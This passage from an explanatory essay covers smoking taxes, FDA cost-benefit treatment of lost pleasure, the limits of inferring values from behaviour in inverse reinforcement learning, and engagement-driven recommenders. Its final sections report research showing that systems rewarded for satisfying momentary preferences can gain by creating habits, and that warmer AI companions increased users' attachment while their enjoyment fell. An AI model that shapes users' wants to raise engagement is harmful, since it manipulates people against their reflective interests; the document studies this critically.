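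If smokers have a present bias, the welfare effect of a tax includes what they gain by smoking less. Suppose two women each smoke 300 packs a year and ignore $3.05 of the harm from each pack. A new tax then adds $1 to the price. The poorer woman cuts down to 200 packs. She pays $200 in tax and loses about $50 of enjoyment, but avoids $305 of harm, so she gains about $55. The richer woman cuts down only to 285 packs. She pays $285 in tax, loses about $8 of enjoyment and avoids $46 of harm, so she loses about $247. Both would do better if the government returned the revenue.

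Gruber and Koszegi found that poorer smokers respond much more to price, and concluded that a cigarette tax probably benefits the poor more than the rich. The rich could benefit more if the poor lose fewer years of life from smoking or put a lower value on those years. The result also depends on why poor people are more impatient, if they are. If they have a lower β, they ignore more of the harm and gain more from a tax. If they have a lower δ, they give the distant future little weight even in their long-run plans, so the tax corrects less. Even if the poor gain on average, those who don't cut down pay the tax without gaining from it.

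Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes*, worked out the best tax for a government that cares about inequality. The tax should be lower when the poor consume more of the good, and higher when the poor are more biased or more responsive to price, so a government that cares more about the poor may want a higher tax. Using purchase records and a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, they estimated the best US tax on sugary drinks at 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce. The same reasoning applies to cigarettes, but the estimate doesn't, because sugary drinks do much less harm per dollar spent.

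### Putting a price on lost enjoyment

American regulators have to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, including rules that reduce smoking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes lowered its estimate of the value of smokers' better health to account for their lost enjoyment. It lowered the estimate by 50 per cent in its 2011 analysis of graphic warning labels, and by 70 per cent in its 2014 analysis of a plan to regulate more tobacco products.

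The idea comes from consumer surplus, the difference between what a person would pay for a good and what she does pay. Suppose a woman smokes 300 packs a year at $8 each, would buy steadily less as the price rose, and would stop at $20. Her surplus is 300 × $12/2, or $1,800 a year. At $30.45 a pack, quitting would save her $9,135 in health. How much lost enjoyment to subtract depends on how much of that harm she already takes into account when she buys. (The example ignores the effect of the habit on itself.)

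| Share of the harm she ignores | Lost enjoyment, as a share of the health gain | Net gain from quitting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 120% | −$1,800 |
| 10% | 110% | −$890 |
| 50% | 70% | $2,770 |
| all | 20% | $7,340 |

If the woman is a rational addict, the pleasure of smoking must outweigh both the price and the harm, so forcing her to quit leaves her worse off. If she ignores all the harm, she loses only her $1,800 of surplus by quitting. The 70 per cent that the FDA subtracted from the estimated health benefits in 2014 would be right for her if she ignored half of the harm. In the second row, a β of 0.9 justifies taxing her but not forcing her to quit.

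Economists and public health researchers criticized the deductions for lost pleasure. In *Accounting for "Lost Pleasure" in a Cost–Benefit Analysis of Government Regulation* (2015), Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner argued that nearly all of the lost pleasure should be left out, because most smokers become addicted when young and later regret it. The evidence on regret doesn't justify leaving out that much, since some smokers enjoy smoking and don't want to quit, and even those who want to quit lose something when they do. But using purchases to measure the pleasure assumes that buying a pack shows what it is worth to the smoker, which isn't true under either the present-bias model or the cue model.

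The argument came up again in January 2025, when the FDA proposed limiting the nicotine in cigarettes and some other smoked products to make them less addictive. FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) says the rule is meant to help addicted people who want to quit. The limit would be 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco (PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, 2025) and would take effect two years after the final rule is published (SBA Office of Advocacy, *FDA Seeks Comments on its Proposed Rule on Tobacco Product Standard*, 2025).

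This time the FDA discusses lost enjoyment but subtracts nothing for it. It puts the benefits at $30.6 trillion over 40 years and the costs at $58 billion, including $1.4 billion for the discomfort of withdrawal and another $1.4 billion for the time smokers spend finding other products. The FDA argues that smokers' purchases are a poor guide to their welfare because most became addicted when young and want to quit. It cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of smokers expressed high or very high discontent about their smoking. It also cites experiments in which smokers liked otherwise identical cigarettes less when they contained less nicotine, which makes it hard to separate a liking for the cigarette from the addiction.

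The FDA analysis concludes that no reasonable allowance for lost enjoyment would change the result, but this depends on rejecting Becker and Murphy's account of smoking. A 70 per cent deduction would leave about $9 trillion of benefits. If smokers were rational addicts like the woman in the example, however, their losses would exceed their health gains by about a fifth, or nearly $6 trillion, which is more than three times the $1.7 trillion benefit from less second-hand smoke. Rejecting Becker and Murphy's account seems justified for most smokers, given how many want to quit, but that is a judgement about psychology, and the size of the benefits is not evidence for it.

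Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that opposes the nicotine limit, argued that it would effectively ban products worth over $80 billion a year that people buy largely for the nicotine, and that a huge black market would follow. The argument about a ban is a practical form of the rational addiction objection. People who want a less addictive cigarette gain from having one on sale, but a limit also takes the ordinary one away from everyone else. The FDA replies that smokers could get nicotine from vapes and other products instead, and it expects no surge in illegal sales.

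In late 2026 the limit was still only a proposal, and FDA described the effects it would have "if finalized". Other policy changes make the outcome harder to predict. In May 2026, after a year of cutting back federal tobacco control, the Trump administration announced a policy that could let large companies sell flavoured vapes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *With commissioner under pressure, FDA opens door to flavored vapes*. An administration relaxing its tobacco rules may not want to finish this one. If it did, smokers who liked the new vapes would lose less enjoyment because of the limit.

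## Inferring a person's values from compulsive behaviour

Two economists can watch the same woman buy cigarettes and disagree about whether they make her better off. Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals by looking for rewards that would explain their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards and a program learns behaviour that earns them.

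Inferring a person's values from her behaviour requires an observation model, an assumed link between what she wants and what others see her do. Most researchers assume that people choose with some randomness but pick better options more often than worse ones. This is reasonable for someone choosing between two cafés, but it means that every lapse by an addict counts as evidence that she wanted the drug.

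### One smoker, three readings

The usual assumption has a simple form when there are two options. The chance that a person smokes is

1/(1 + e^(−V))

where V is how much better smoking is for her than not smoking, in units that depend on how random her choices are. If V is 0, she smokes half the time.

The hypothetical smoker introduced at the start smokes on 8 evenings out of 10, after passing a shop on her way home. If we take her choices at face value, V = ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, so she seems to value smoking.

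Now suppose that the shop triggers Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode on 75 per cent of evenings, when she smokes regardless of her preferences, and that she chooses freely on the other 25 per cent. If she smokes on 8 evenings in 10 overall, she must smoke on only a fifth of her free evenings, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Her free choices give V = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The same behaviour now implies that she dislikes smoking as much as she previously seemed to like it. The estimate depends heavily on how often the cue triggers the hot mode.

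| Evenings on which the cue forces her to smoke | Free evenings on which she smokes | Inferred value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 79% | 5% | −3.00 |

Every row fits her evenings equally well.

Her choices can also be read as present bias. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that a cigarette gives her an immediate benefit b and a later harm h. When she chooses on the evening itself, she halves only the harm, so b − 0.5h = 1.39. When she chooses a day ahead, she halves both because both lie in the future. She then asks for a cigarette only 2 times in 10, so 0.5(b − h) = −1.39. Solving the two equations gives b = 5.55 and h = 8.32. Judged by her advance preferences, before multiplying by β, each cigarette leaves her 2.77 worse off, twice the loss in the cue reading.

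Her day-ahead choices count against the direct reading, which predicts that she would ask for a cigarette 8 times in 10 then too. If each figure comes from ten choices, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time. But the direct reading could still be right if her circumstances change between the two choices. Suppose a cigarette is worth +1 to her on 8 evenings in 10 and −10 on the other 2, when she has a bad cough. She smokes on the 8 good evenings. If she has to decide a day ahead, before she knows how she will feel, smoking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so she says no, and her plan is consistent even though her choices differ.

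Her evening and day-ahead choices can't separate the cue reading from present bias, because both predict that she chooses to smoke 80 per cent of the time on the evening and 20 per cent the day before. Her choices on a route home that passes no shop could separate them. If she has cigarettes in her bag and meets no other cue, she should smoke 20 per cent of the time under the cue reading and 80 per cent under present bias. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know which is right, because a new route home would prevent most of her smoking under the cue reading but none of it under present bias.

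### Estimating wants, beliefs and biases together

An observer can use a person's choices to judge which explanation of them is most likely. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and warned that a model could predict her behaviour well without identifying what she values. Their program considers many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how random their choices are, and whether they are time consistent, naive or sophisticated, and works out which of them would be likely to act as the observed person did. The time-inconsistent people discount hyperbolically, giving an outcome d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means steeper discounting.

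Evans and colleagues tested the program on a simulated person who walks around a small town looking for lunch. In one scene she heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, as a naive person might. In another she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated person might. In the hardest test she makes three trips and gets doughnuts on two. Counting her choices suggests that she prefers doughnuts, and a model without time inconsistency gives the same result by treating the trip to the café as random. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour on that trip looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

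The researchers then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as agreement with the program. But the sampling error with 50 judges is about 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. What people already knew also affected their explanations. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen earlier trips suggesting that she liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. Those who saw a single trip with no history favoured mistaken beliefs or a simple preference, as did the program.

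Agreement with human judges is a limited test, because the program and the judges could both be wrong. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard. One possible test would be to give the program a smoker's evening choices and see whether it predicts which restrictions she will pay for.

Beliefs make the inference harder. If a noodle shop on the route to the café is closed, she may have taken the detour to eat there, not knowing it was closed. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices can't identify a person's discounting, rewards and beliefs together without further assumptions. Researchers often assume that people's beliefs are correct. That would be a mistake for the sports bettor in the earlier example, who gets $5 worth of enjoyment from a $100 bet and wrongly expects to break even. An observer who thought she knew that she would lose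 $7.50 on average would conclude that the excitement was worth at least $7.50 to her.

Some false beliefs disappear with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They proved that some methods can recover the learner's preferences, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it. They assumed that the learner's mistakes fade over time. This assumption may fit the experimenting smokers in Orphanides and Zervos's model, but it does not fit someone who keeps relapsing for the same reason.

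### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Even a large amount of behaviour may not be enough to identify a person's values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into her reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", the rule that turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. If a cue forced a smoker to smoke every evening, she would have a planner of this kind, and we could infer nothing about her wants from her smoking.

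A natural reply is that such explanations are contrived and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations of the smoker are then among the simplest:

- She wants nothing and smokes by reflex.
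- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. A person who values her health and pursues it imperfectly would behave identically to one who values ill health and whose planner works against what she wants. The second explanation takes little more to describe because it only adds a minus sign to the values and another to the planner.

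The theorem that any wants fit any behaviour is proven, but the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the many details a full account of human bias would need. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but only by building the answer into it.

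Observing more behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including on a walk home past no shop. That walk could distinguish cue-triggered mistakes from present bias only because the observer had already limited the possible explanations to those two. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of restriction a normative assumption, because it is a judgement about what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be derived from observation alone. People make these assumptions all the time and often agree on them, which is why the idea that a smoker wants to be ill seems absurd. They agree much less about whether a smoker's real wants are shown by her smoking in the evening or by her plans the day before, and economists disagree about this when they set a tax.

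### What discounting leaves undetermined

Suppose the observer sees only the smoker's evening choices and makes the ordinary assumptions that she pursues her wants with some randomness and is time consistent with a known discount factor δ. Her choices fix b − δh at 1.39, where b is the benefit of smoking and h is the later harm. They don't fix b and h separately, because raising b by δx and h by x would not change her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour identifies rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, which depend on the person's state.

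For a time-consistent person, it doesn't matter that more than one pair of b and h fits her choices, because every such pair implies the same answer about whether smoking is worthwhile by her own discounting.

If she has a present bias, with β at 0.5, her evening choices reveal only b − 0.5h, the benefit of smoking minus half the harm. A benefit of 1.39 with no harm fits those choices, and so does a benefit of 5.55 with a harm of 8.32. By her long-run standard, which counts the harm in full, she gains 1.39 from smoking in the first case and loses 2.77 in the second. Even an observer who knows her β exactly can't tell from these choices which case is hers.

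Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that even unlimited observation of a naive or sophisticated person does not reveal her rewards precisely enough to work out what she should do under a different discounting rule, such as the exponential rule that economists use for her long-run welfare. The result holds in nearly any setting with a limited number of steps, whenever the two rules weight the next step differently relative to the present one.

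Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym to show how the same wants can lead to different behaviour. Joining has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16 one step later, and the benefit, worth 30, comes one step after that. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins but doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated person never joins. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to the preferences she had at the start and so joins and exercises.

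The smoker's day-ahead choices supplied a second equation, but it resolved the ambiguity only by assuming that a cigarette she orders in advance gives her the same benefit and harm as one she buys on impulse. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not make this assumption. If she is embarrassed to ask a researcher for a cigarette, her refusals may reflect that embarrassment rather than her view of smoking.

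Extra assumptions can make the inference possible. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) found conditions under which an automated investment manager could recover both a client's tastes and a very general pattern of discounting from her spending and investments. Their theoretical result assumes that the manager knows how the market behaves and sees the client's best plan in full. It also assumes that her discount weights attach to particular dates, such as the year a child starts college, so she has no reason to abandon her plan as those dates approach. An addict who relapses after planning to abstain violates this last assumption.

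### What a wrong observation model costs

Real observers will get the observation model at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far a small error can distort the inferred wants. Misjudging how random a person's choices are does not distort them seriously. If the smoker's choices are twice as random as the observer thinks, her +1.39 should be +2.77, but smoking still ranks higher.

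Even a small error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose that smoking does a woman harm worth 1,000 next year, in the same units as before, and that we can infer from her choices a net gain of 1.39 by her own discounting. If her discount factor is 0.99, the pleasure must be worth 991.39. An observer who assumes 0.98 infers a pleasure of 981.39. If he then used her true discount factor to judge her welfare, he would conclude that smoking leaves her 8.61 worse off.

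Skalse and Abate show that no standard model can rule out such errors. They measure the distance between two sets of wants on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action identically. Any mistake about a person's discount factor or about where her actions lead can produce an error of 0.5, which means that the inferred wants are nearly unrelated to her true ones. A slight inaccuracy in the record of her behaviour can also produce a large error.

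These are worst cases. If the harm were worth 10 instead of 1,000, the same mistake about the discount factor would change the estimate by only 0.1. The risk of a large error is greatest when a large pleasure and a large harm nearly cancel, as in addiction. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some possible wants in advance might limit the errors, but the observer would have to be sure not to rule out the true ones.

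Better psychology also helps. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong observation models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. They doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. Another possibility is to learn the observation model from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is also an obstacle to learning the model from the same record used to infer the person's wants.

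### Holding several models at once

An observer who doesn't know which model is right can give each one a probability and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose he starts by giving each of the three readings of the smoker a probability of one third, then records ten evening choices and ten day-ahead choices. With each reading's best-fitting values, this record is about 47 times less likely under the direct reading than under either of the other two, so the probability of the direct reading falls to about 1 per cent. The cue reading and present bias remain equally probable, however many more choices of the same kind he records.

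This is still useful, because both remaining readings imply that she would be better off not smoking. But he can't tell whether to suggest a new route home or a deposit contract. The method also fails if the true explanation isn't on his list. For example, if she is the consistent planner with the occasional bad cough, he will end up almost certain that one of two wrong readings is true.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines several models of planning in a way that might suit addiction. Its program assumes that a person always wants the same things but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. The program was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of next actions in the road crossing and 71.8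 per cent in the driving game, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Measures of how far ahead people looked correlated with their self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness.

A smoker who looks only a few minutes ahead near a shop, and years ahead at home, would fit this model well. But the wants it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so its better predictions came from a better account of planning and aren't evidence of a better account of what people want. Neither task involved craving. Applying the model to the smoker would also exclude Laibson's theory, in which cues change wants, because the model assumes that wants stay the same in every situation.

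### Advance choices and varied cues

Advance choices are attractive evidence of a person's values because she makes them with no cigarette in sight. The drinkers in Schilbach's Chennai study, for example, chose their payment scheme days ahead and gave up money to be sober. But a person choosing in advance may misjudge her craving or, like the smoker with a cough, lack information that she will have later. An observer who lets the advance choice overrule the later one has also already assumed that the earlier choice better reflects her values.

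Varying the cues is more informative, as the walk home showed. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under suitable conditions, watching the same person in two environments is enough to identify her rewards. How much varying the cues helps depends on the kind of bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a person who learns by trial and error which option works best.

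One result concerns a fixed bias in how a person perceives outcomes. Suppose a nicotine gum relieves craving half the time, but a user notices the relief only half of the times it comes. She will treat the gum exactly as an unbiased user would if it worked a quarter of the time. An observer who sees only their actions can't tell the two users apart, however long he watches.

Confirmation bias is different, because it grows with the person's confidence. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail many times in a row. A biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up. The test doesn't work on the gum user, who recognises failures as an unbiased person would. These results are theorems supported by simulations, not experiments on addicts, but removing cues has a similar limit, because it reveals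 only a bias that responds to the cues. If the smoker still smokes on 80 per cent of evenings without passing a shop, that fits present bias, but also any other cause unrelated to shops.

A fall to 20 per cent would be ambiguous too. Suppose the shop makes her crave a cigarette, so that smoking is worth +1.39 to her when she has passed it and −1.39 when she hasn't. Suppose she also has the strongest form of projection bias, so she expects to feel tomorrow as she does today. When asked on a calm morning, she wants a cigarette 20 per cent of the time. She smokes on 80 per cent of evenings if she passes the shop and on 20 per cent if she doesn't. The cue reading predicts the same percentages, but here the cigarettes she buys at the shop are worth smoking once the craving has come. Asking her again during a craving would reveal the projection bias, as it would in a smoker's forecasts of quitting.

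The walk also has to remove the cue completely. If a friend smoking outside a bar triggers the hot mode on 40 per cent of evenings along the new route, she will smoke on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52 per cent of evenings, about midway between the two predictions. An observer could get cleaner evidence by deliberately exposing her to cues, but this might cause someone trying to quit to relapse.

### Asking her

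The simplest option is to ask the smoker what she wants. Her answer can express things her purchases can't, such as regret, and if she said she wished she didn't smoke, that would count against the direct reading. But an answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it takes an observation model too. Suppose that 95 per cent of smokers who want to quit say so, and that 40 per cent of those who don't want to quit also say so because it sounds respectable. In the 2022 survey, 67.7 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, so the true share would be about 50 per cent.

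People's judgements of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people reported different values when the order of the questions changed, and other research in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. They conclude that a person's own assessment can't settle which of her actions were mistakes, because it depends on her history and on how she is asked. A smoker who has just watched a film about lung cancer may give a different answer from one who has just heard a friend defend the pleasures of smoking, and an observer would need another reason to trust one answer over the other.

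## Recommender systems and assistants that learn from habitual use

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts or videos each user of a platform sees. It usually ranks them by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent, so it treats what people do as evidence of what they value. This is the same inference as concluding that smokers value smoking because they smoke, but applied to millions of people at once.

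### When longer use means more value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten all the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it fails because it observes only their behaviour.

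In the model, a user scrolls through a series of items. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each one until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Each item also costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. Her impulsive self ignores all this. With probability p (here a probability, not a price), an item hooks her and she goes on to the next whether or not she has had enough, much as in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. On average,

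items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants, and the second covers the items she sits through afterwards. She knows these averages and doesn't open the app if a session would leave her worse off.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. If nothing hooks the user, she watches two items and gains 4. If q rises to 0.75 because the content holds her interest longer, she watches four items and gains 8. If q stays at 0.5 but the content hooks her, with p at two-thirds, she also watches four items but gains only 2. A platform that records only time spent can't distinguish the last two cases.

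Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The table shows the effect of raising p, first with v fixed at 3 and then with v rising from 3 towards 5. In the second case v rises too because content that is hard to put down may also be better.

| p | Items per session | Value if v is fixed | Value if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | she stays away | 0.2 |

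If v is fixed, a platform that keeps lengthening sessions ends up at a p of 0.8, where its users gain nothing and any further increase makes them quit. If v rises with p, some moreishness is good for users, and the best p for them is 0.5.

Sessions can also be too long when none of the content is moreish. Five dull instructional videos (v at 1.5 and q at 0.8) keep her watching for longer than the two good ones, but are worth only 2.5 to her in total, compared with 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the longest sessions are not the most valuable, the content that produces them is either more moreish or holds interest longer while giving less per item. Time spent is a good guide to value when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

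### Data that would tell the cases apart

More data on session lengths would not help the platform, because swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths. With v = 3 and W = 1, a user with q = 0.7 and p = 0.5 watches 4.3 items on average, as does one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.7, but the first gains 5.7 from a session and the second gains 1.7.

Asking users how worthwhile a session was would distinguish the two users. After a ten-item session, the first user is 13.6 better off on average and the second is 0.6 worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, among long sessions, satisfaction rises with length if q is larger than p and falls if p is larger. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few answers may be enough to judge how far to trust the clicks.

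Behaviour can help too, if the platform looks beyond the length of sessions. Longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest moreish content. So does a large drop in use after the platform adds suggested breaks, since a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If playing the next video automatically increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably more moreish. But each inference assumes that the designer knows how the feature affects people, and a break might reduce use simply by annoying them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that data alone can't supply this knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same limit for inferring wants in general.

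The model also leaves out habit, as its designers acknowledge, because a user's past viewing doesn't change p, q or v. Habit could also lower W. Suppose a heavy user with p at 0.8 loses touch with her friends, so that W falls from 1 to 0.5. The value of a session rises from 0 to 3, but only because she gives up less by watching.

### Learning from whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging content by whether people return. They work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In their model, every visit makes another visit more likely, partly through impulse, which fades quickly, and partly through the value the user got, which fades slowly. Her rate of return at any moment is

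μ + the sum over past visits of [a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)]

where μ is her basic rate, t is the time since each visit, a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that impulse and value directly trigger, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. In most of their simulations b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal and t is in days, impulse adds four times as much as value to the rate of return just after a visit, but a day later value adds five times as much as impulse. The content of a visit determines its a₁ and a₂, so a designer can compare visits to learn which content brings people back for its value.

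Agarwal and colleagues prove that every part of their model can be recovered from enough data, provided that the effects of value and impulse fade at different speeds and the content varies enough. In simulations, the estimates were accurate, except that value and impulse became hard to separate when both faded at the same speed. Ranking content by estimated value gave the simulated users the most value possible, while ranking by a mixture of value and impulse gave them roughly half as much, even when the two conflicted only mildly. These users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show that real people behave this way. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is often untrue of a system that adapts to them.

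For an addictive good, a slowly fading tendency to return is a poor sign of value. By this measure, a smoker who returns to the same shop every day for 30 years would look very satisfied. In the phone experiment, about 30 per cent of the habit survived for three weeks, so a designer using this method could mistake much of it for value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, and cite evidence that people generally return more to services they value. Return visits may therefore be a better guide to value than clicks for most content, but they are least reliable for the content most likely to form a habit.

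### Asking people what they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

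Users rated the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. The tweets it picked also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

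Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because fewer came from the other political side and they contained less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed, so people's considered answers can be partisan too.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the new ranking could use only about 20 tweets per person. The survey also asked about tweets one at a time. Someone might want to see every tweet in her feed and still wish she had stopped after ten, so the answers could miss overuse entirely.

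### When the system changes what people want

All these methods treat a person's wants as something a system discovers, whereas *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) allows for the possibility that the system changes them. The paper replaces the single fixed reward function in the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions with a family of reward functions, and the system's actions can influence which one the person has. She may therefore score the same event differently at different times.

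In an invented example, a woman values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening with a companion app at 1. After one evening with the app she has a habit, and she then values friends at 2 and the app at 4. The table shows the total value of 30 evenings by three standards.

| Whose tastes count | Friends every evening | App every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hers before the habit | 90 | 30 |
| Hers at the time of each evening | 90 | 117 |
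| Hers after the habit | 60 | 120 |

A system that aims to satisfy whatever a user wants at the time does best by giving the user a habit. The paper argues that existing methods of aligning AI systems with people's wishes may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence.

Learning from choices can make this worse, because a system can infer from them how much better one option is than another but not how well off the person is. The heavy smoker in the earlier example gains more from each cigarette than the light smoker does, although she is worse off overall. A system that measured its success by how strongly people prefer what they choose would score better by turning light smokers into heavy ones.

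In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system can create wanting that outlasts liking, the pattern Berridge and Robinson described for drugs. They altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

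Participants rated the assistant out of 100 after each conversation. At first they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. They found the warmer versions no more helpful. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single conversations, before the advantage of warmth has shrunk.

The researchers measured wanting separately, mainly by asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warmer versions, and it grew over the month while liking for those versions fell. Participants who had used the warmer versions also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, but a second study found no such effect a month after a single conversation. The warmer versions did not detectably improve emotional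 or social health. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment.

Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of participants, but that share means little by itself because about a quarter would have shown this pattern if both had drifted at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version of the assistant instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 when they also talked about personal matters instead of politics.

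Sadness at parting is not the same as craving, however, since people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. The study also fixed how often people talked to the assistant, so it can't show whether they would have used it more and more. Still, the results count against judging an assistant's value by whether people return to it, because participants' intention to come back grew as their enjoyment declined.

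### Is it paternalistic to overrule clicks?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without argument, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. A critic such as Whitman could say that a designer who demotes what people click on is substituting his judgement for theirs. A woman's choice to watch gossip videos after a hard day may reflect what she needs better than her survey answers do. A designer could also call anything he dislikes impulsive.

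A designer can't avoid choosing between a user's impulsive and reflective selves, because a feed has to have some order, and ranking by clicks favors the impulsive self. But this doesn't show that the designer should favor the reflective self.

A better reply is to let users choose, through time limits, suggested breaks or an alternative feed, such as the recent tweets Twitter offered alongside its ranked feed. A limit that users set for themselves is no more paternalistic than a deposit contract. But few people use such tools unprompted, and settings can have unexpected effects. Kirk and colleagues warn that the seemingly trivial choice of a friendly tone for an assistant can increase a person's later demand for AI companionship.

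Some interventions protect people other than the reader, so they aren't paternalistic. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility towards political opponents without showing readers more from their own side. A designer who does this is addressing an externality and doesn't need a theory of what the reader really wants.

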